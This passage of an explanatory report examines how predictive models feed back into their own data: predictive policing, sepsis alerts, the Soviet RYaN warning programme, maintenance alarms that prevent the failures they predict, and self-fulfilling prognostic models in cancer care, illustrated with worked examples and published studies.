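The Oakland figures come from an earlier simulation by Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*. They chose drug crime because a health survey let them estimate it without relying on the police. To estimate the number of drug users in each square of the city, they combined that survey, the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics. The estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, with largely non-white and low-income residents, had about 200 times as many drug arrests in 2010 as areas outside those clusters.

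Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have sent extra patrols to each grid square of the map. Compared with white residents, Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate, and people of other races at 1.5 times the rate, although estimated drug use was similar across the groups.

In this simulation, the algorithm only reproduced an imbalance already in the records, without any feedback from its own recommendations. Lum and Isaac added feedback in a second run by increasing the crimes observed in each targeted square by 20% and including the added crimes in the data for the next days' forecasts. The predicted crime rate in targeted squares, relative to the others, then rose above its level in the first run.

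The second run shows how the algorithm responds if patrols find more crime, but not whether they do, because the 20% was an assumption. Critics objected mainly to the first run, arguing that people do not always take drugs where they live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession. Lum also pointed out that the feedback result does not depend on the drug-use estimates. Even if the records were representative at the start, adding discoveries only in targeted squares would make them unrepresentative.

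### The vendor's reply

PredPol's main reply was that its software did not use this kind of data. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told Mic that the company did not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. He later said PredPol used crimes "as reported to the police by the victims themselves". A burglary victim usually phones the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, so if his description is right, the feedback in the urn model would be weak.

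In practice, the automatic feeds from police departments included incidents reported by officers as well as by the public, according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), an investigation with Gizmodo. Four of the 38 agencies studied used the software to predict drug crimes between 2018 and 2021. MacDonald said that the company advised against this but left the decision to its clients. Isaac cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the things the software could predict.

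The company's own description, reprinted by Santa Cruz Tech Beat, lists the type, place and time of each incident and a case number as the only information it collects. The list does not include who found the incident, so nobody can use these data to filter discovered incidents without also filtering the ones residents reported.

### A randomised trial in Los Angeles

Field evidence on arrests comes from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. The boxes came from either the algorithm or the division's own crime analyst, chosen at random each day, and officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. The three divisions had 124, 152 and 234 usable days.

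Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests under the two conditions. The proportions of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests per division were unchanged in two divisions and slightly lower in the third on days with the algorithm. Inside the boxes, however, arrests roughly doubled. Brantingham and colleagues attributed this to the algorithm's success in choosing places with more crime, and divided the arrests by the number of recorded crimes:

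| Division | Arrests per crime, analyst's boxes | Arrests per crime, algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 10.3% | 10.7% |

Only the Foothill difference was statistically significant, and it was a decrease.

This is good evidence that replacing an analyst's map with the algorithm's did not greatly change who was arrested in those divisions. It provides much less evidence about feedback. Both maps sent officers to suspected hot spots, so any bias that the analyst and the algorithm shared would cancel out in the comparison. The map officers used also changed from day to day, while the crime records carried over. If a patrol on Monday added incidents to the log, both the algorithm and the analyst could use them on Tuesday.

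Dividing by recorded crimes can also hide the effect that the urn model describes. If extra attention in a box doubled both the crimes logged and the arrests made, arrests per crime would stay the same. An effect that large is unlikely for the targeted crimes, which are mostly ones that victims report, but Brantingham and colleagues counted crimes and arrests of every type.

Isaac, a co-author of the Oakland study, objected to that pooling and added that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. Brantingham and Mohler had helped found PredPol. They acknowledge in their paper that arrests are an imperfect proxy for stops and searches, and that the result might not hold if a department fed in arrests or offences that police enforce at their discretion.

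### Arrests with and without a prediction

The Markup (2021) later investigated 5.9 million predictions made in ordinary use, and 11 departments supplied arrest records. It reports that arrest rates in predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day. Places with many predictions tended to have high arrest rates in general.

This comparison is closer to the counterfactual test than the Los Angeles one because it is between days with and without a recommendation in the same place. The two findings are compatible because an algorithm that picks busier places than an analyst does will have more arrests in its boxes, even if its predictions lead to no additional arrests.

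The lack of a same-day effect could mean that officers followed the predictions without making more arrests, or that they ignored the predictions. The data are not enough to tell which. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) notes that only one jurisdiction had shared enough data on when officers visited the boxes, and the earlier account describes those data as too sparse to trust. The comparison would also miss a slow effect, such as officers getting into the habit of patrolling an area on every shift.

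A housing complex in Elgin, Illinois, shows how hard it is to identify the loop in a single place. Police made 121 arrests there in under three years. Those incidents and emergency calls went into the software, which issued 2,900 predictions for the complex over 29 months. The deputy police chief said officers were there because of separate programmes focused on the complex. If so, the pattern looks like a runaway loop, but the predictions did not cause the police attention that produced the data. By this report's definitions, the growth in records would be exogenous.

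Police records depend on where police look, and an algorithm trained on them will reproduce that pattern. Nobody has measured how much the algorithm's recommendations then added to a real city's records, so the evidence for that half of the loop is weaker.

### Tests that carry a doctor's suspicion

Hospitals have the same problem on a smaller scale, because a doctor who suspects an illness orders tests for it. The main example is sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors who suspect it measure lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients), send samples to the laboratory to grow bacteria (a *culture*), and start antibiotics.

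Many sepsis models use these actions as inputs. Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University Hospital, included whether staff had measured lactate or given antibiotics. In *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) report that such indicators improved the model's performance. That makes sense, because an order shows that someone who has seen the patient is worried.

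It is also what makes the input fragile. In the group of emergency patients that Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, used to build their own models, doctors had measured lactate in 99% of those with sepsis and 49% of those without. Suppose a model has learned those two frequencies, and a patient's other readings put the risk of sepsis at 10%. An order for lactate multiplies the odds by 99/49, which raises the risk to about 18% before the laboratory has reported anything. The group contained extra suspected cases, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show the mechanism:

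1. The model's score crosses a threshold and sets off an alert.
2. A nurse orders lactate because of the alert, without any separate suspicion.
3. The model treats the order as it treated orders in its training data, as a sign that a clinician was worried.
4. The next score is higher, although neither the patient nor anyone's knowledge of the patient has changed.

A normal lactate result could lower the score, so the loop won't necessarily escalate. The loop is most misleading in the hours before results arrive, or when the model records only that a test took place.

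The opposite error may be more dangerous. With the same frequencies, the absence of a lactate test divides the odds by 51 and cuts a 10% risk to 0.2%. The doctor sees a low score, feels reassured and puts off the test, and the score stays low because there is no test. Prasad and colleagues call this an "awareness deadlock" and attribute it to *diagnostic suspicion bias*, meaning that test data depend on a clinician already suspecting the illness. They cite a published model whose developers filled in missing results with −9,999. For lactate, where a low value is a good sign, this is equivalent to giving every untested patient an impossibly reassuring result. They also cite a review of 107 clinical prediction models, none of which accounted for the fact that doctors do not test patients at random.

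One way to avoid this loop is to use only readings that staff take from nearly everyone, because an alert can't affect whether those readings exist. This can make the model a good deal less accurate. Prasad and colleagues built a model from age, sex and the vital signs taken on arrival, and its AUC on held-out patients was 0.77. Adding three yes-or-no questions for staff and a note of major existing illnesses raised it to 0.83.

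This evidence shows that doctors' orders carry information about their suspicions and that models use it. The deadlock itself is still hypothetical. Prasad and colleagues describe the bias as a theoretical risk and did not observe doctors delaying tests because of a low score.

### Epic's updated sepsis model

Two evaluations from 2026 examined the second version of a sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input. An earlier study, which the second evaluation cites, found that the first version's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, worse than chance, when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began. Much of what that version detected was apparently the doctors' own response.

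Sepsis-3, the usual research definition of sepsis, creates another route for feedback. It requires signs of organ failure and a suspected infection, and software identifies the suspicion from orders for a culture and antibiotics. If an alert leads a doctor to place those orders for a patient with failing organs, the patient can be recorded as having sepsis. The alert then counts as correct, even if the patient never had an infection.

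Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems where the new version was setting off live alerts. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Unlike the old version, the new one ranks patients accurately even before doctors' orders show that they suspect sepsis.

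Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts may have changed what doctors ordered and so inflated the measured accuracy. They give two reasons to think the effect was small. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, and all four systems had already been using alerts from the old one. But the second reason weakens the first, because if the earlier rate also came from a period with alerts, the stable rate shows only that the new alerts did not produce more sepsis labels than the old ones. How either set changed the number of labels compared with no alerts remains unknown.

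A silent trial avoids this problem. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores, so the scores could not prompt any orders. The AUC for Sepsis-3 was still 0.89, well inside the range that Wong and colleagues found with live alerts, so high accuracy evidently does not require feedback. However, the comparison is between different hospitals, and feedback could still have modestly inflated the AUC at the four with live alerts. Wong and colleagues considered running both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

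The silent trial also shows that a model's predictions can depend on doctors' suspicions even when no feedback is possible. The AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when predictions were restricted to those made before the first order for a culture or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they were restricted to those made before the first lactate order. Dutta and colleagues nonetheless conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with that fall. Part of it may come from a change in which patients were compared, since another measure of accuracy, which depends on how common sepsis is, rose at the same time. Wong and colleagues found almost no fall with their own lactate cut-off, so the size of the effect is unsettled.

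One operating rule shows most clearly that the new version depends on clinicians' choices. On Epic's advice, hospitals disregard its scores during a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is available. Between 9.8% and 30.1% of the sepsis cases at the four health systems met the definition within that hour, before anyone had obtained a count, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude them from the published accuracy figures.

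### RYaN, a warning system that requested its own evidence

Selective observation does not require machine learning. In 1981 the Soviet Union started an intelligence programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", to detect preparations for a Western first strike. Sources on its history include *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, and *A Cold War Conundrum*, a 1997 study by the CIA historian Benjamin Fischer.

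The headquarters of the KGB, the Soviet security service, gave its officers in other countries lists of possible signs of an attack, such as lights burning late in government buildings and unusual activity at blood donation centres. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later described the result as a vicious circle. Officers reported alarming signs because headquarters had asked for them, often without believing an attack was coming. Headquarters took the reports as grounds for alarm and asked for more.

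Officers in the urn model record real crimes at their true rate, but RYaN's officers had a reason to supply the requested signs even if they doubted them. The lists also gave them little opportunity to report evidence that no attack was coming. A lit window is weak evidence of a coming attack unless someone knows how many windows are lit in a normal week.

East German intelligence files confirm that such lists of indicators existed. The evidence that officers reported things they did not believe comes largely from Gordievsky, and it does not show how much their reports changed Moscow's assessment. Soviet leaders also had reasons for worry that did not come from RYaN, including the new American missiles that NATO began to deploy in Western Europe in late 1983.

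## When acting on the warning prevents the predicted event

A *self-defeating prediction* makes its own outcome less likely because people act on it. Repairs and treatments can prevent a failure or a death, which then never enters the record, whereas police patrols can add crimes to the record that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Plant operators buy failure alarms in order to prevent failures, but this causes problems when someone later compares the alarms with what happened or refits the model to the new records.

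### A thousand machines

Suppose a plant has 1,000 machines. Each year 100 of them show a vibration pattern that carries a 50% risk of failure, and the other 900 carry a 2% risk. In the first year nobody issues warnings, and 50 + 18 = 68 machines fail. Developers fit a model to these records that correctly estimates the risk for both groups. The alarm threshold is 20%, so in the second year the plant repairs all 100 machines with the pattern. Repair prevents 80% of the failures in this group, so 10 of these machines fail instead of 50, and the plant's total falls to 28.

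The developers then refit the model to the second year's records. Only 10% of the machines with the pattern failed that year, so the new model estimates their risk at 10%, which is too low to set off the alarm. In the third year the plant repairs none of these machines, and the total returns to 68. The next refit raises the estimate back to 50%, which is high enough to set off the alarm again.

| Year | Model's risk for the pattern | Alarm | Failures with the pattern | All failures |
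|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No model | No | 50 | 68 |
| 2 | 50% | Yes | 10 | 28 |
| 3 | 10% | No | 50 | 68 |
| 4 | 50% | Yes | 10 | 28 |

Each refitted model fits the previous year's data but predicts the next year incorrectly. From the second year on, the plant averages 48 failures a year, when it could have had 28 by keeping the first model unchanged.

The cycle occurs only if the threshold is between 10% and 50%. With a threshold of 5%, the refitted model would still flag the pattern and the repairs would continue. The cycle also requires staff to act on most alarms, since repairing half of the flagged machines would leave their failure rate at 30%, above the threshold. Refitting to all past years instead of the latest one slows the cycle without ending it. The average failure rate for the pattern falls from 50% to 30%, 23%, 20% and, after four years of alarms, 18%, and the alarm stops.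 From then on, it is off every fourth year.

Fybish and Susnjak list this kind of oscillation among the risks of models that influence their own data. They also warn that later patients may not receive the treatment that made their risk look low.

### Why a useful warning looks like a false alarm

The plant can misjudge its model even if it never retrains. In the second year, 90 of the 100 alarms were not followed by a failure, and an ordinary audit would count all 90 as false alarms. But repairs prevented failures in 40 of those machines, and the other 50 would have survived without them. An engineer might distinguish some of the prevented failures from the unnecessary repairs by examining the old bearings, but a doctor has no equivalent part to examine when a patient stays well.

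The usual accuracy measures fall too. From the first year to the second, the model's AUC drops from 0.84 to 0.63, and the share of failures that occur in machines with the pattern drops from 74% to 36%. If repairs prevented every failure among flagged machines, the AUC would be 0.45, which is worse than chance. A bad model could produce the same second-year results, because 10 flagged machines and 18 others would also fail if the pattern's true risk were 10% and the repairs did nothing.

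Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) described this problem in medicine in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...*. They argue that the more a model and the treatment it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade, and that refitting may not be the best response. Balcarcel and colleagues add that the apparent errors can undermine clinicians' trust and lead them to drop a model that is preventing harm. They suggest that when clinicians follow the recommendations closely, poor measured accuracy could be a sign of success. As the plant's record shows, it could also mean that the model is overcautious.

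Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated the effect with a published model based on health records. Whenever the model flagged an untreated patient, they changed the record to "treated" with a chosen probability. If that patient had suffered the bad outcome, they erased it with a second probability. The model's predictions never changed, but its AUC dropped significantly as the two probabilities approached 1. In further simulations, raising the treatment rate by 16 percentage points made the share of alarms that were correct look about 65% lower than it was, and made the share of bad outcomes that the alarms caught look about 40% lower.

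Ansari and colleagues show that acting on alarms does not change the share of unflagged patients who stay well, provided the model affects treatment only through those alarms. In the plant, 98% of the machines without the pattern survive in every year. This figure can show whether the model is missing failures, but not whether its alarms are justified.

### What a repair does to the sensor record

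If a repair prevents a failure, the earlier readings never get the label that the failure would have provided. Miller and Dubrawski note that failures may be rare or absent in training data for this reason, particularly in safety-critical systems, where staff service or replace parts before they fail. The repair date is a poor substitute for the missing failure date, because staff often do the work when a maintenance window is free, whether or not the part is close to failing.

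Miller and Dubrawski say that when staff replace a single part near failure, analysts can often assume the replacement is as good as new. In a machine with many interacting parts, however, a repair may change both the present wear and the speed of further wear. The repaired machines in the example still failed at 10%, five times the rate of the machines that never showed the pattern. If they vibrate as quietly as the others after the repair, a model fitted to these later readings would give all 1,000 machines a risk of 2.8%, which is far too low for the repaired ones and slightly too high for the rest. The difference can be large in practice, as it was for the South African mine pumps.

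Some actions change how a part wears without repairing it. *SurvCF(t)* (Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that looks for the smallest realistic change in a vehicle's operating conditions that would lengthen its predicted life. The goal is to let a vehicle at risk of failure finish its trip and reach the workshop. If an operator follows such advice and reduces the load, the part wears more slowly, but the maintenance log has no entry to explain its longer life.

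### Repairs as censored records

*Survival analysis* is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event when some of the events are missing from the data. A record is *right-censored* if observation ends before the failure. In the notation that Karazian and colleagues use, each machine has an observed time

*T* = min(*T*\*, *C*),

where *T*\* is the time of failure and *C* the time at which observation stops. A marker δ is 1 if the failure came first and 0 if the record is censored.

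The model estimates the *hazard* *hₜ*, the chance that a machine fails in week *t* if it has lasted until then. A machine that fails in week 3 contributes (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)*h*₃ to the likelihood, the probability of surviving two weeks and failing in the third. A machine that staff replace at the end of week 3 contributes (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₃), with no term for week 4 because no one knows whether it would have failed then.

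Censoring the records of repaired machines is more careful than naive retraining, which treats a repaired machine as one that was never going to fail. Karazian and colleagues warn that discarding censored records, or treating them as failures, also biases the estimates. But censoring alone does not solve the plant's problem. The table is based on the assumption that staff do all the repairs at the start of the year.

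| Treatment of the 100 repaired machines | Estimated failures per 1,000 machines without repairs |
|---|---|
| Use their outcomes after repair | 28 |
| Leave them out | 20 |
| Count each repair as a failure | 118 |
| Censor them at the repair, ignoring the vibration pattern | 20 |
| True value | 68 |

The standard methods assume *independent censoring*, meaning that the machines that leave the data would have failed at the same rate as comparable machines that stayed. This is reasonable when observation stops because the study has ended, but false when an alarm stops it, since the machines that trigger alarms are the ones most likely to fail. An analyst who ignores the vibration pattern applies the 2% failure rate of the remaining 900 machines to all 1,000 and estimates 20 failures.

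The analyst can include the vibration readings and compare only machines with the same pattern. The independence assumption then holds if staff base repairs on the alarm alone and the alarm depends only on recorded readings. However, the plant repairs every flagged machine, so the data don't show how long a flagged machine would last without repair, just as a hospital that always treats has no data on the untreated risk. The analyst could extrapolate from machines with milder vibration, but the estimate would depend on the assumed relationship between vibration and time to failure.

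As with police patrols, the survey statisticians' weighting works only if some cases are left alone at random. If staff repaired a random 80 of the 100 flagged machines, 10 of the other 20 would fail, and weighting would correctly estimate that 50 of the 100 would have failed without repairs. If staff repaired all 100, there would be no unrepaired machines to weight. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that real organisations often use a fixed cut-off to decide who gets an intervention, which rules this method out. Their example is hospitals that offer extra help to patients whose readmission risk score is above 10, and they mention infrastructure maintenance as a field with similar problems.

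Leaving some machines unrepaired doesn't help if staff choose which ones based on information missing from the data, such as a grinding noise that the sensor doesn't pick up. The estimate is then biased, as it was when the chart left out patients' frailty.

### The formal result on naive updating

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, describe in general terms what happens when analysts replace one risk score with another. Their introductory example is influenza. A risk assessment leads to widespread vaccination, the disease becomes less common, and a new assessment based on the later data could suggest that vaccination is no longer necessary.

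In this framework, staff record a patient's risk factors, doctors receive the current score and may intervene, and the outcome follows. Analysts then fit the next score to the risk factors from before the intervention and the outcome from after it. Suppose a score identifies a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission, and doctors take patients off it. In the next data set, patients who were on the drug at the start of the year have few admissions, so the new score underestimates the drug's danger.

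If ρ₀ is the first score, fitted when nobody was using one, it estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the risk of outcome *Y* given the recorded factors *X*. Its replacement estimates

E[*Y* | *X*, do(ρ₀)],

the risk when doctors have received ρ₀. But the hospital withdraws ρ₀ when it installs the replacement, and with it the conditions that the new score describes.

For a patient with given risk factors, each score then depends only on the one before, so that ρₑ = *h*(ρₑ₋₁) in round *e*. Liley and colleagues assume that higher values of the risk factors mean more risk, that a higher score prompts a larger intervention, and that both relations are smooth. It follows that *h* always slopes downwards, because a higher score leads to more treatment and therefore to a lower score next time. They prove three things about it:

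1. There is exactly one score *z*₀ that reproduces itself, so that *h*(*z*₀) = *z*₀. This is the forecast that comes true.
2. If the slope of *h* at *z*₀ is below −1, the scores do not converge to *z*₀ unless they start there. They tend towards a stable alternation between two values.
3. The scores do converge if √(*k*₁*k*₃) + √(*k*₂*k*₄) < 1. Here *k*₁ and *k*₂ limit how strongly doctors change the recorded and unrecorded risk factors in response to the score, and *k*₃ and *k*₄ limit how strongly the risk responds to those changes.

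The scores either settle on a single value or end up alternating between two. Each score is a decreasing function of the one before, so a higher score lowers the next one and raises the one after that. Every second score therefore moves in only one direction and, because it must stay between 0 and 1, approaches a limit.

The forecasts in the earlier hypotension examples converged with a slope of −0.75 and alternated with a slope of −1.5, which fits this result. The theorem does not cover the plant alarm, because the alarm's threshold makes *h* jump. No forecast for the vibration pattern matches the rate that results from issuing it, but the forecasts alternate between 10% and 50% in the same kind of cycle. The theorem applies separately to each combination of risk factors. In a worked example, Liley and colleagues find that scores converge for some patients and oscillate for others under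 the same treatment rule, so a stable average score would not show that every patient's score was stable.

Convergence does not guarantee a good result here either. Liley and colleagues consider a hospital that wants to prevent as many bad outcomes as it can with limited treatment. They show by example that using the score reached by repeated updating may not achieve this.

They also constructed a case in which a better method appears to be worse. The first model was crude. It assigned a risk of 73% to patients whose two risk factors had a positive sum and 20% to everyone else, and its average error, measured as distance from the true risk, was 0.124. The second model used logistic regression, which had exactly the right form for the untreated risk, and its average error would have been 0.056 without interventions. After doctors had acted on the crude model's scores, the second model's average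 error was 0.197, because the interventions had made the risk jump at the boundary between the two groups and a smooth logistic curve could not fit that jump. Managers who compared 0.124 with 0.197 would probably keep the crude model.

The framework assumes that every round has new patients with the same overall mix of risk factors, and that the effects of treatment wear off by the next round. The theorem also assumes that each score fits its data perfectly, so collecting more data would not remove the oscillation. Liley and colleagues accept naive updating where nobody acts on the score. Otherwise, they suggest remedies such as a hold-out set of patients who receive no score.

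### A simulation with intensive care records

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, estimated how large these effects could be with realistic patient data. They used 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The admissions were real, but the use of the models was simulated. Vaid and colleagues varied how often clinicians followed a model and how well the resulting treatment worked, and examined three situations:

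| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Developers retrain a model that predicts death, once, after a period of use | It loses 9% to 39% in specificity |
| Developers create the death model after a model for acute kidney injury has been in use | The death model loses 8% to 15% in specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at the same time | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

*Specificity* is the share of patients without the outcome for whom the model raises no alarm. Vaid and colleagues kept sensitivity fixed, so the model predicting death always caught 90% of deaths. The losses in specificity therefore mean more false alarms for the same number of deaths caught.

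In the second and third situations, the problem extends beyond a model's own training data. If kidney alarms lead to treatment that saves some patients, the readings that set off those alarms will look less dangerous to anyone who later builds a model to predict death. Those developers may not know that the kidney model was in use. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid calls this a "model-eat-model world" and recommends that health systems track the people affected by predictions.

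No method of updating the models maintained performance in every simulated setting. The ranges are wide because the losses depend on how often clinicians follow the alarms and how well treatment works, which hospitals rarely know in advance. Vaid and colleagues chose both values, so the simulation shows what would happen if those values were correct, but not what they are on a real ward. It also covered only models that predict a yes-or-no outcome from tables of admission data.

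### Measurements from working hospitals

Few published studies isolate and measure this effect in deployed systems, even counting those from 2025 and 2026. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. Calibration drifted in all of them, often before any detectable change in discrimination. The drift was more closely associated with missing and late input data than with changes in the patients. Kopanitsa did not separate out the cases in which clinicians had prevented the predicted outcome, so the share of the drift that came from successful warnings is unknown. Kopanitsa also excluded systems that developers had retrained, and so could not observe the cycle that Liley and colleagues describe.

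*Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, a 2026 paper on a model that predicts death after surgery, reports a modest fall in AUC compared with the original model. Clinicians intervened in response to the model's output, so feedback may have contributed to the fall. However, they used the tool in only some cases, and the original data included outpatients while the new evaluation covered inpatients. This difference in patients could explain the fall without any feedback.

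Growing overestimation of risk does not by itself show that a prediction is self-defeating. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the average death rate predicted by the EuroSCORE model rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The model's ability to rank patients by risk showed no systematic decline. Successful warnings would produce a similar pattern, but the explanation offered at the time was that anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved, which may have made surgeons more willing to operate on high-risk patients.

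There is better evidence on whether acting on an alarm prevents harm at all. The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of the sepsis alert system TREWS with 6,877 patients in five hospitals. When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Patients were not randomly assigned to a quick response, so part of the difference may come from other features of those patients or their care. Even if the quick response caused all of it, the reduction is much smaller than the 80% in the machine example. A group with a 50% risk would have a rate of about 41% in the next set of records, and retraining would switch off the alarm only if the threshold lay between 41% and 50%.

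## When acting on the prediction brings the event about

A *self-fulfilling prediction* makes its own outcome more likely because people act on it. In medicine, this can happen when staff respond to a poor prognosis by doing less. If a hospital stops treating patients who a model predicts will die, more of them die, and the records appear to confirm the predictions. The model's measured accuracy can hold steady or even improve, so nothing prompts anyone to investigate. By contrast, a plant that repairs flagged machines sees a puzzling number of apparent false alarms, which can prompt an investigation.

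Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) gave an early example in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. A model predicts that certain cancer patients will do badly, so doctors relieve their symptoms instead of trying to cure them, and the resulting deaths reinforce what the model learned. Doctors also give less treatment to patients with a poor outlook when no AI is involved. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) notes that doctors use the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients for whom they expect treatment to be futile.

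### Better accuracy and more deaths

The main example in van Amsterdam and colleagues' paper is a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. Developers build a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and the hospital decides to treat only patients with a good predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it helps and keeps giving it to those it doesn't.

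Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind.

| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | All survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70 | 50 | 120 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 70 | 30 | 100 | 0.70 |

For two groups of equal size with survival rates *a* and *b*, where the model ranks the first group higher,

AUC = ½ + (*a* − *b*) / [2(*a* + *b*)(2 − *a* − *b*)].

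Rates of 0.7 and 0.5 give a score of 0.60, and rates of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.70. The model's forecasts are the same in both rows. Its score is higher in the second row only because 20 more of the patients it ranked low have died.

### When a model is both harmful and self-fulfilling

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out in general when this happens. In their setup, each patient has one yes-or-no feature *X*, such as a fast-growing tumour, and a yes-or-no outcome *Y*. The model *f* predicts the probability that *Y* = 1, and doctors treat the patient only if *f*(*X*) is above a threshold λ. They call the pair (*f*, λ) *self-fulfilling* if the model's AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. They call the model *harmful* to a group if the group's average outcome is worse than under the old policy.

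They make three main assumptions:

- Before deployment, doctors treated either everyone or no one.
- After deployment, they treat one group and not the other.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

The model is self-fulfilling if the treatment does not lower the chance of *Y* = 1 in either group, and it is not self-fulfilling if the treatment lowers that chance in both groups. The model is harmful exactly when the new policy withdraws a treatment that helps a group or introduces one that hurts it.

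The first result holds because the new policy changes treatment for only one group. In the tumour example, that group already had the lower survival rate. Losing an effective treatment lowers its rate further, and the wider gap makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

Neither result depends on how accurate the model was beforehand, so a high AUC on historical data, even from other hospitals, does not show that a treatment policy based on the model will be safe.

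A rising AUC can also be good news. If the hospital had treated nobody and now gives an effective treatment to the patients with the best outlook, the gap widens because those patients do better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues' table for interpreting a change in AUC therefore also takes account of the old policy and of whom the model selects for treatment:

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Old policy | If AUC rises, the model was | If AUC falls, the model was |
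|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with the best predicted outcome | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at highest risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at highest risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The plant with 1,000 machines fits the last row. It went from repairing nothing to repairing the machines at highest risk, and the model's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.63 because the repairs prevented failures the model had predicted.

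The table is easy to misuse. If doctors had previously treated half of each group, the new policy would change both groups' outcomes, and a higher AUC could mean that one group gained while the other lost. A new drug or an unrelated guideline could also change the AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for judging a model that a hospital has already deployed without proper evaluation.

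They also tested whether harmful self-fulfilling models require extreme numbers, by calculating results before and after deployment for thousands of combinations of group size, baseline risk, treatment effect and old policy. According to an appendix to the paper's 2023 preprint, the AUC rose after deployment in all 1,560 combinations where the treatment raised the chance of the outcome in both groups, and fell in all 1,508 where the treatment lowered that chance in both. When the treatment had opposite effects in the two groups, the AUC could rise or fall.

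Harmful models with a rising AUC appeared even among treatments that help patients on average, and some of the increases exceeded 0.1. This did not require extreme treatment effects or strong differences in effect between the two groups. The combinations included treatments that multiplied the odds of the outcome by up to 2.5 in one group and up to 6.25 in the other. For comparison, radiotherapy in the tumour example above multiplies the odds of survival by 2.3 for patients with fast-growing tumours. Van Amsterdam and colleagues chose the combinations themselves, so the results don't indicate how often hospitals deploy such models.

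### What good calibration after deployment means

A calibration check would have caught the problem in the tumour example, since the model predicted 50% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 30% of those patients survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result about this. If a model is calibrated on historical data, it stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, either doctors treat patients as before or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. The core of the proof is that, for each group,

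change in outcome rate = change in share treated × effect of treatment.

For fast-growing tumours, the share of patients treated falls from 100% to 0%. Treatment adds 20 percentage points to survival, so the survival rate falls by 20 points. The rate would stay the same only if the share treated did not change or the treatment had no effect on survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions.

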